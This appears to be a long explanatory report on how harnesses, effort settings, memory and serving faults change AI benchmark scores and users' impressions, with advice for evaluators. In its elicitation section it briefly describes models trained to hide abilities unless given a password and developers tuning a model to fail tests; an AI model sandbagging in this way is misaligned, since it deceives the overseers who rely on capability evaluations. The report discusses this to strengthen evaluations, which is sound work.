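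The evidence about game-specific harnesses doesn't really rebut OpenAI's argument, because the only knowledge of a game in retained reasoning is what the model has worked out for itself. The foundation also says in its policy that it tries to give humans and AI systems the same test, and a person doesn't forget the plan after every move. But the comparison with people only partly favours OpenAI, because the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

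Using identical software doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The Standard harness keeps the working a model writes in its visible reply but discards its private reasoning. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the common harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

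François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. General settings are allowed if the provider didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every user. Chollet accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue", because providers offer different settings, but considered it tolerable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

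In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Some of the gain comes from a generous scoring rule. Sol first played at xhigh effort, then replayed at max effort any game on which it had scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

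Tools can have a similar effect even when they contain no strategy for the games. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code in a sandbox. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the real game. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

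Chollet's rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing why a provider developed a feature, which outsiders can't easily check. What the rule allows may also change. The April paper predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would be built into providers' own services, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning. A program-writing harness could become a standard feature in the same way, and the rule would then allow it.

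### Two scores for each model

The foundation's policy now allows both harnesses and requires a label on each result, because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness tests how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down, while the Provider Adapter tests how well it plays with the memory features its provider designed for it.

The two can give different rankings. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Standard scores of three recent models, shown here beside the best scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

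| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon get their best scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably does too. With that adapter, all three models score close to the maximum, and Astra leads by 2.3 points, which is little more than one game. With the Standard harness, Claude scores highest and the models differ by up to 31 points. The Standard harness is now more informative for comparing strong models, but its scores partly reflect how well they manage without their usual memory.

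Scores can easily be reported without the harness that produced them. The *Results* page has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness, so it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people repeated this comparison and acknowledges that TNW did too. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, and it is due to the model. The remaining 37 points came with the change of harness.

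### Interfaces and scaffolds in other tests

Memory settings affect other agent tests too. Epoch AI cites a comparison that the Chinese developer MiniMax ran on tau-bench, the customer-service test. MiniMax's model scored 23 points higher through the company's own interface than through Chat Completions, the standard interface that most providers support. OpenAI reported a gain of at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API. Lost reasoning could explain both differences, though Epoch AI doesn't give a cause. Reasoning can also be lost by accident, as when a bug in Claude Code dropped what the model had worked out earlier.

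An evaluator may use the standard interface because it works with nearly every model, which avoids writing separate code for each provider. However, the interface disables features for only some models. A gap of 23 points is larger than the difference between the scores of many competing models.

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15%, probably because scaffolds differ in the instructions, tools and memory they give the model. On a bug-fixing task, for example, one scaffold might offer only a command line, while another adds a tool for searching the code and a reminder to run the tests before finishing. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because a stronger model can work out for itself the guidance a good scaffold would provide.

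### VerifierBench: no harness helps every model

If some scaffolds were simply better than others, evaluators could pick the best one and use it for everything. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found otherwise. They gave agents 222 tasks from other benchmarks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. The agent didn't have to do the task itself. It had to write a verifier, a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. Yin and colleagues then ran each verifier on hidden examples of both kinds and calculated

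score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100.

A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

The researchers ran 19 models in the same harness, Pi, then tested 17 other combinations of model and harness. The table compares Pi with each model developer's own harness.

| Model | Developer's harness | Score in Pi | Score in developer's harness |
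|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 52.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 35.7 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 14.2 | 5.0 |

Some rankings reverse when each model runs in its developer's harness instead of Pi. Astra goes from beating Opus 4.8 to losing to it, and Sol goes from leading Gemini 3.5 Flash by 17 points to trailing it by 24. All four OpenAI models did worse in Codex than in Pi, even though OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in Codex. Those settings may suit ordinary coding work better than writing verifiers.

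Results for the other combinations are just as mixed. Claude Code raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus by 8.7 points but lowered Sol's by 6.5. Two independent harnesses, OpenClaw and mini-swe, each lowered Sol's score by more than 17 points and made almost no difference to Qwen's.

Yin and colleagues generated each set of verifiers only once. If the tasks are treated as independent and each verifier accepts either all the valid solutions or none, the standard error of a difference between two harnesses is roughly 5 points. Chance could then explain Astra's 4-point loss in Codex but not Sol's 27-point loss. The reasoning settings also differed, which is a larger problem. In the surviving logs, Opus 4.8 ran at high effort in Claude Code but with reasoning switched off in the Pi runs whose logs record a setting. Some of Opus 4.8's 12-point gain may therefore come from reasoning rather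 than the harness.

Two cases show how a harness can affect the result. On one task, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out a customer's exchange to see what the database should look like afterwards, and its verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. In Pi, it never managed to carry out the exchange, and its verifier accepted none. On a booking task, the verifier that Sol wrote in Codex required a data format that the task didn't, and rejected all seven valid solutions. Sol's own test skipped the format check, so it didn't reveal the mistake. The verifier Sol wrote in Pi accepted all seven. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the cases don't show how common each problem is.

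VerifierBench also compares effort levels, without the ceiling that complicates the Astra results on ARC-AGI-3. Going from low to high effort changed Astra's overall score by only +0.5 points in Pi and −1.3 in Claude Code. High effort raised scores on coding tasks by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but lowered them by 5.4 and 3.6 points, respectively, on tasks where the verifier had to check the state of an environment, such as a shop's database.

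A limit in the test may have reduced performance at high effort. On the 127 coding and environment tasks, an agent could run code in the task's environment only 20 times in total, whether to explore or to test its verifier. In Pi, Astra used all 20 runs on 4 tasks at low effort and 77 at high effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks at high effort, it used them all before writing a first version of the verifier, which left none for testing it. At low effort, this happened on none of the 32. A larger allowance might have changed the high-effort result, as retaining reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3.

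## Why can a model seem worse or inconsistent in informal tests?

A chat app or coding tool is a harness too, and the company that runs it can change the effort level, the memory or the instructions while the model's name stays the same. In March and April 2026, many users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that Claude had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, and the company's toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

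### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Claude Code users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed at medium. Pro subscribers could not change the setting in Cowork or the desktop app, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

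The bug came from an attempt to save time and computing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user asked Claude to fix a login fault and came back after a long lunch, Claude still had a record of which files it had changed but not of why, and each new turn removed more of its reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost the reasoning for the current step.

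Users saw this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also forced Anthropic's servers to keep reprocessing the conversation, which the company believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic added the length instruction because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one test out of many could be chance, but that is less likely because both models dropped.

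### Why it looked like one uneven decline

Users experienced different combinations of these changes. Someone who kept the default effort and often returned to old sessions would have seen Claude get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, recover in two steps by 10 April, and get worse again on 16 April. Someone who had chosen high effort and started a new session for each task would have noticed nothing until 16 April.

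Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at max effort. The lower default effort setting can't explain that, but the reasoning bug might if he was returning to idle sessions. How often people met the bug depended heavily on their working habits. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions of the sort he leaves for an hour or more, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

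Nolan's article appeared on 14 April. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active that day. Users were describing their experience over weeks, so complaints could continue after the company had fixed a fault.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude used to read several files before an edit but had begun editing with much less preparation, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users without reducing it.

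Cherny's reply is a good objection to Laurenzo's measurements of reasoning, but hiding the reasoning wouldn't change which files Claude read before editing. However, Laurenzo dates the shift from late February to early March, so part of it may have come before the lower default on 4 March. The three causes Anthropic gave fit the symptoms she described but don't confirm everything in her analysis.

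### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual complaints. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The reasons differed for each change.

The tests did show that the lower default reduced performance, but Anthropic judged the loss small enough to accept in return for shorter waits. The users who complained cared more about the loss, perhaps because their tasks were harder than average.

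The reasoning bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a benchmark run wouldn't normally trigger it, because it doesn't pause that long mid-task. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

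The length instruction passed several weeks of testing because the original set of tests did not show the drop. A drop of this size is also hard to detect. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks without the instruction and 77% with it, an evaluator needs about 2,900 independent attempts with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but it may still be large.

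A single user would struggle to notice such a drop. Someone who gave Claude 20 tasks a day for the four days would expect about 16 failures without the instruction, give or take three or four, and the instruction would add two or three. Users who were sure that Claude had got worse that week may have had tasks on which the instruction did more harm than in Anthropic's test, or they may have seen more failures than usual by chance.

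### Routing and serving faults in 2025

Some earlier complaints arose because requests went to the wrong model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT, including a fast one and others that reasoned before answering, and an automatic switch chose between them. On launch day the switch failed for several hours, and queries that needed reasoning did not reach a reasoning model. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

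Someone who selected the reasoning model directly did not depend on the switch, so two people could try GPT-5 on the same afternoon and disagree about how good it was. But the fault lasted only part of a day and can't explain all the disappointment. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that the fast model improved much less than the reasoning model. Altman also promised to change how the switch chose between models, which suggests that it sometimes chose badly even when it was working.

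In the same month, three serving faults affected Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic.
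- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.
- An update in the same week exposed a bug in the software that picks out the most likely next tokens. Sometimes it discarded the likeliest one. The bug depended on details such as batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

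The misrouted requests show how a small average effect can be a serious problem for a few people. Even if every misrouted reply had been useless, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered an average score by less than a point. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages. If the software misroutes 0.8% of messages at random, each user has about one message misrouted. If users always stay on the server where they started, eight users have all their messages misrouted and the other 992 have none.

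About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud service.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the company relied too much on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

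When users complain that a model is getting worse, the cause may be several small problems rather than one large fault. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated such complaints about Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small problems, but no single one that would explain a lasting decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy fell as a session went through more rounds of compaction, and more sessions were using compaction than before. A bug that made the model change language in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, while OpenAI's tests favoured simple set-ups, so some people may have had worse results because they were using the product differently.

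### Two people testing "the same model"

Even when nothing is broken, two people comparing notes on a model may have used different systems, because an app can use one name for several models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since October 2026 GPT-6 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat has meant GPT-6 Luna for free users and GPT-6 Sol for most subscribers, while the "Pro" reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT's Work and Codex modes have their own list of models.

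One name can also refer to two versions of a model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation that did not apply to the version in Work and Codex. A user who reached a message limit might get a smaller model instead. In July 2026 this fallback was GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the model menu.

OpenAI removed automatic switching in ChatGPT for free users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, except for safety purposes, so it now explains few differences in ChatGPT's performance. Users now have to ask for more reasoning, and someone who leaves the app on its quick setting may be judging a model that hardly reasons.

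A setting's effect can change while its label stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2. It also shortened Extended, the longest of the three, by mistake, so people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

The effort setting can also mislead API users. In *The Non-Obvious Impact of Reasoning Defaults*, Anand describes using GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap reasoning model, to check students' work against a six-point list. With effort set to minimal, the model marked a perfect file as lacking a section and not mentioning a data format, although both were there, and it sometimes passed files with missing sections. At the default setting, medium, it marked the work correctly, using about 3,000 more reasoning tokens and taking five more seconds.

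Anand doesn't say how many files he tried, so this is an anecdote, but it shows how easily someone could conclude that the model can't follow a checklist. He also realised that his chart of models by price and quality had the same problem, because it combined the price of GPT-5 Nano with its quality at high effort, which uses many more tokens.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt that the API does not include. Anthropic publishes one version, used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions used with web search on, so an outsider can't fully reproduce the app through the API.

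Memory and personal settings make the same app behave differently for different users. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, and subscribers can save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions. A person who once asked for brief answers may still get them months later and think the model has become superficial. A temporary chat leaves out memory, custom instructions and plugins by default, which makes it a better starting point for a comparison.

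ChatGPT turns a very long paste into an attachment unless the user moves it back into the message, whereas a program that uses the API can put the whole text in the prompt. If ChatGPT retrieves only parts of the attachment, the model may miss something it would have found in the full text.

### Small samples and shared failures

Most informal tests are also very short. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and someone tries each once on the same five prompts. If all the results are independent, the chance that a model with success rate *p* gets exactly *k* right is

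C(5, k) p^k (1 − p)^(5 − k).

Given these chances, the better model wins about 50% of the time, ties about 27%, and loses about 23%. So if 100 people each ran this test and posted the result, about 23 would report that the weaker model was better. The weaker model would still win about 18% of the time with 20 prompts, and about 4% with 100 prompts.

Informal tests are often unfair because people choose the prompts after seeing a failure. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve a problem 80% of the time. A user sees the new model fail and tries the same problem on the old one. If the old model succeeds, as it will four times out of five, the user will probably conclude that the update made things worse. To compare the models fairly, the user would have to ignore the failure that prompted the test and run both again.

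Some of these results then spread more easily than others on social media. A screenshot of a famous model getting simple arithmetic wrong is funny and takes seconds to understand, while a well-made program is harder to show. Axios notes that GPT-5 was strongest at coding, where its successes were unlikely to go viral, while users shared its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. The number of shared failures also depends on how many people try the model. If a new model makes mistakes half as often as the old one but three times as many people test it in launch week, there will be 50% more failures to share.

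A poll includes more people, but those who answer may not be representative. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that more than 60% of over 1,200 votes from Android Authority's readers said Gemini had got worse in recent months. These readers chose to vote on a question about decline, after the site had covered complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber", so the margin of error of about 3 points for a random sample of that size doesn't apply. The result shows that many of them were dissatisfied, but not whether Gemini's answers had changed.

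### What informal tests do well

Users noticed the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic's evaluations reproduced it. They had their own projects and habits, such as leaving sessions open overnight, and together they covered conditions that nobody had thought to test. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. OpenAI's Codex team made user reports more useful by linking them to the exact hardware that produced each reply.

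A single response can be strong evidence of a fault if a working system would almost never produce it. One example is a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases changes to its servers. A wrong answer to a hard question is weak evidence, because every model gets some wrong.

People also notice qualities that a benchmark may not score. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on ARC-AGI-3 when using its own memory features, but *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback from users. Mowshowitz considers the model highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. Altman accepted that OpenAI had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". The user feedback and the benchmark score could both be accurate, because solving a puzzle and understanding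 a vague request are different abilities.

Users are much less reliable at identifying causes. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude because the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denies this, and the three changes explain much of what users saw without any deliberate weakening. Anthropic's reasons for the changes did include reducing the number of tokens people used, as well as their waiting time.

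### Turning an impression into a comparison

Someone who thinks a model has got worse, or that one model is better than another, can check with a small test:

1. Save the exact prompt, any files and the full reply, along with the date, product, model name and effort level.
2. Turn the impression into something countable. "Claude has got lazy" could become "Claude edits files that it hasn't read".
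3. Choose about 30 tasks from ordinary work before running any of them. The prompt that failed can be one of the 30, but its original result shouldn't count.
4. If the complaint is about an app, test the app. A test through the API would have found nothing wrong with Claude in April 2026. To compare the models themselves, use the API with the same prompt and tools, and set the effort level explicitly.
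5. Start each attempt in a new conversation with memory off. If the problem seems to occur only in long or old sessions, recreate those conditions for both versions instead.
6. Alternate between the two versions, so that a busy or faulty server is likely to affect both, and repeat each task if the cost allows.
7. Hide the model names before marking the answers.
8. If there is a clear difference, change one setting at a time to find out which one causes it.

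When two success rates near 80% each come from one attempt at 30 tasks, the standard error of their difference is about 10 percentage points, so only a large gap will stand out. Users also often can't go back to last month's version of an app to compare. People who depend on a model can save a few tasks and their results while it is working well, then rerun the tasks when they suspect a change.

micjm's blog post *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) did something similar on a larger scale after users complained about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. It uses data from a system in which two agents attempt the same real task, and compares the number of reasoning tokens each model used with the number its opponents used. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had used about as many as their opponents, but both 6.2 models used far fewer. The opponents faced the same tasks, so a change in users' requests can't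 easily explain the drop. micjm infers that OpenAI was trying to save money, but the token counts can't show that. They also don't show that shorter reasoning caused the complaints. Testing that would mean running the 6.2 models on the same tasks at a higher effort level.

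## How should evaluators choose, control and report these settings?

An evaluator has to know what question a test should answer before choosing its settings. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a score as the success rate of a model on particular tasks, with a particular harness, environment and budget, rather than as a fixed property of the model. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know the success rate it will get for its money, while a government checking whether a model could help attackers wants to know the highest rate a skilled person could achieve with it, so no single choice of settings suits both.

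Evaluators should score every model the same way, whatever the purpose of the test. NAAIMES advises using the same graders and criteria throughout, because otherwise differences in scores would partly reflect differences in grading. How strictly evaluators should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers does depend on the test's purpose.

### Four ways to compare models

Suppose two models have the following scores and average costs per task. The figures are invented.

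| Effort | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62%, $0.10 | 70%, $0.30 |
| Medium | 70%, $0.25 (default) | 73%, $0.45 |
| High | 76%, $0.60 | 75%, $0.60 (default) |
| Max | 80%, $1.50 | 77%, $0.90 |

At default settings, B wins by 5 points. With each model at its best setting, A wins by 3. With both set to high, A leads by 1 point. With a limit of $0.90 per task, running A at max costs too much, so B leads 77% to 76%. All four comparisons are correct, but someone who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

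Identical settings are best for measuring the effect of a single change, such as a new scaffold or model version. They are harder to achieve when comparing models from different developers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same scaffold, prompts and total token limits, but ran Anthropic's models at xhigh effort and OpenAI's at high. Identical settings also disadvantage a model that relies on a feature the shared harness lacks, as happened with retained reasoning in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

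Running each model at its best settings estimates what it can do when set up well. This favours models that the evaluator knows how to tune and those with more settings to try. It also leaves out the price, which in the example is $1.50 per task for A and $0.90 for B.

Testing with default settings measures the performance people get if they change nothing, as many users do. It disadvantages a model whose developer chose a low default to save money or reduce waiting time. The results also go out of date when the developer changes the default, even if the model stays the same.

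An equal-cost comparison suits a buyer with a fixed budget, but it disadvantages expensive models, and a price cut can change the result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared budgets for security agents by calculating what completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at a lower spending limit, such as $0.80 per task. The limit covered paid search tools as well as tokens. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, a hacking test. On BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points below $0.80. Agents on that test often spent more on further searches after missing the key evidence.

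Methods with the same token limit can still differ in cost. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* allows 131,072 tokens for a direct answer to a mathematics or programming problem, and a multiple of that for more elaborate methods. Because a method may stop long before its limit, the paper also reports how many tokens each one used and how much it cost in dollars.

Evaluators who plot the score against the budget don't have to pick one budget for everybody. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats ability as such a curve, with spending measured in money, time or tokens. In the invented example, the curves cross, with B scoring higher at $0.90 per task and A scoring higher at $1.50.

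### Elicitation for safety decisions

In an ordinary comparison, poor settings are unfair to a model. In a test of dangerous abilities, they can make a dangerous model look safe. If *p* is the chance, before the test, that a model has some ability, and *d* is the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it, then after a failed test the chance is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

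Suppose *p* is 30%. If elicitation is strong and *d* is 95%, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If elicitation is weak and *d* is 40%, a failure lowers it only to about 20%. Both tests give a score of zero, so an official who mistook the weak test for the strong one would underestimate the risk by about a factor of ten.

A small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8% of the institute's shorter hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. The institute had previously tested models on these shorter tasks with a budget of 2.5 million.

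Low token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving. The institute measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with that budget.

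A larger budget helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the institute, measured the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
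| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two coding tests partly reflect small increases in the budget. The HealthBench result is better evidence of a real limit, because a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the weakest evidence, since it comes from only 12 problems.

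A model could also submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but much less realistic for someone asking a question whose answer they can't check.

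To judge whether a budget is large enough, an evaluator can check if the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the rise in points for each tenfold increase in the budget. If a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.6% with 10 million, the growth is 0.6 / 0.301, or about 2 points. They call growth below 1 point weak. A flat curve can still mislead, because a time limit or a poor scaffold can stop progress as well as a lack of ability.

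More tokens can't make up for every fault in a test. METR (2024) offers guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work by somebody else. It gives three reasons not to test the model exactly as it is. Someone might steal the model and train it further, users might find better prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the ability. The guidelines have evaluators sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

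- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on any task. Examples are refusals, a wrong token limit and a prompt that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator should fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. The evaluator should try to reduce them on a separate set of development tasks, then accept those that remain in the final test.
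- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept what remains.

This scoring would be far too lenient for a public ranking, but it makes sense when underestimating a model is the worse mistake. METR is also suspicious of reruns and exclusions that lower the total score. It described the guidelines as informed guesses based on experience, and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

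An evaluator can also test how well its elicitation techniques work. *The Elicitation Game* describes training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then checking which techniques uncover the ability without the password. Such a test gives some idea of *d*, although an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody has noticed.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ in skill, expert knowledge and access to computing. Results from a huge budget show what a well-funded group could do, but results from a small budget may be a better guide to the abilities of an amateur.

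### A procedure for controlling the settings

An evaluator can do the following on a small set of tuning questions, and keep the questions for the final score separate.

1. **Reproduce a known score.** Run a model that already has a reliable published score on the same test, with the same settings if they are available. A gap much larger than chance would explain suggests a fault in the harness, and it is better to find this before testing a new model.
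2. **Read the raw outputs.** Check successes as well as failures, and make sure the settings took effect. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) first confirmed that its five effort levels sent five different requests to the provider. A provider may still ignore the setting, so the evaluator should also check that the number of reasoning tokens changes.
3. **Sweep the effort level.** Run every level that might matter, including the default, on tasks that leave room for improvement.
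4. **Repeat the runs.** Run one setting twice and put the two sets of results through the analysis as if they came from different settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check, called a null test. If the analysis often finds a difference, it is treating chance as a real effect.
5. **Vary one setting at a time.** If two settings may affect each other, test all four combinations of the two. Effort and memory may have affected each other in this way on ARC-AGI-3.
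6. **Count truncations, timeouts, refusals and serving errors separately.** They may fall mostly on one setting. In 150 runs on hard software tasks, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded six timeouts and four empty solutions, all at high or xhigh effort.
7. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Before running the final questions, write down the main comparison, the number of attempts, the rules for retries and exclusions, and the smallest difference that would matter.

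Reading the outputs can change the conclusion of a comparison of effort levels. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* chose one of its tasks because Claude Opus 5 had passed only 29 of 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement. Faults in the checking program had caused both failures. After the repair, the model passed all 31 checks at every effort level, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The comparison therefore measured the cost of extra effort on an easy task and doesn't show how much it would help on a hard one.

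*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* required at least one model to solve between 30% and 80% of the tasks at low effort, so that the tests would be neither too easy nor too hard. It selected tasks by their structure, without looking at which models had solved them, to avoid the bias of picking tasks after a failure.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that even a careful pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would have let the agent solve more tasks. The transcripts may show this, for instance if the agent repeatedly fails because it lacks a particular tool.

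### Paired comparison on the same questions

When evaluators test two settings on the same questions, they should compare the results question by question. This removes the uncertainty in the measured difference that comes from some questions being easier than others under both settings.

In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight of the 89 tasks and gained five when effort rose from high to xhigh.

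| | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at high | 68 | 8 |
| Failed at high | 5 | 8 |

The score fell by (8 − 5) / 89, or 3.4 points. If effort made no difference, each of the 13 tasks that changed would be equally likely to go either way, like 13 tosses of a coin. The chance of eight or more losses is

[C(13, 8) + C(13, 9) + … + C(13, 13)] / 2¹³ = 2,380 / 8,192 = 0.29.

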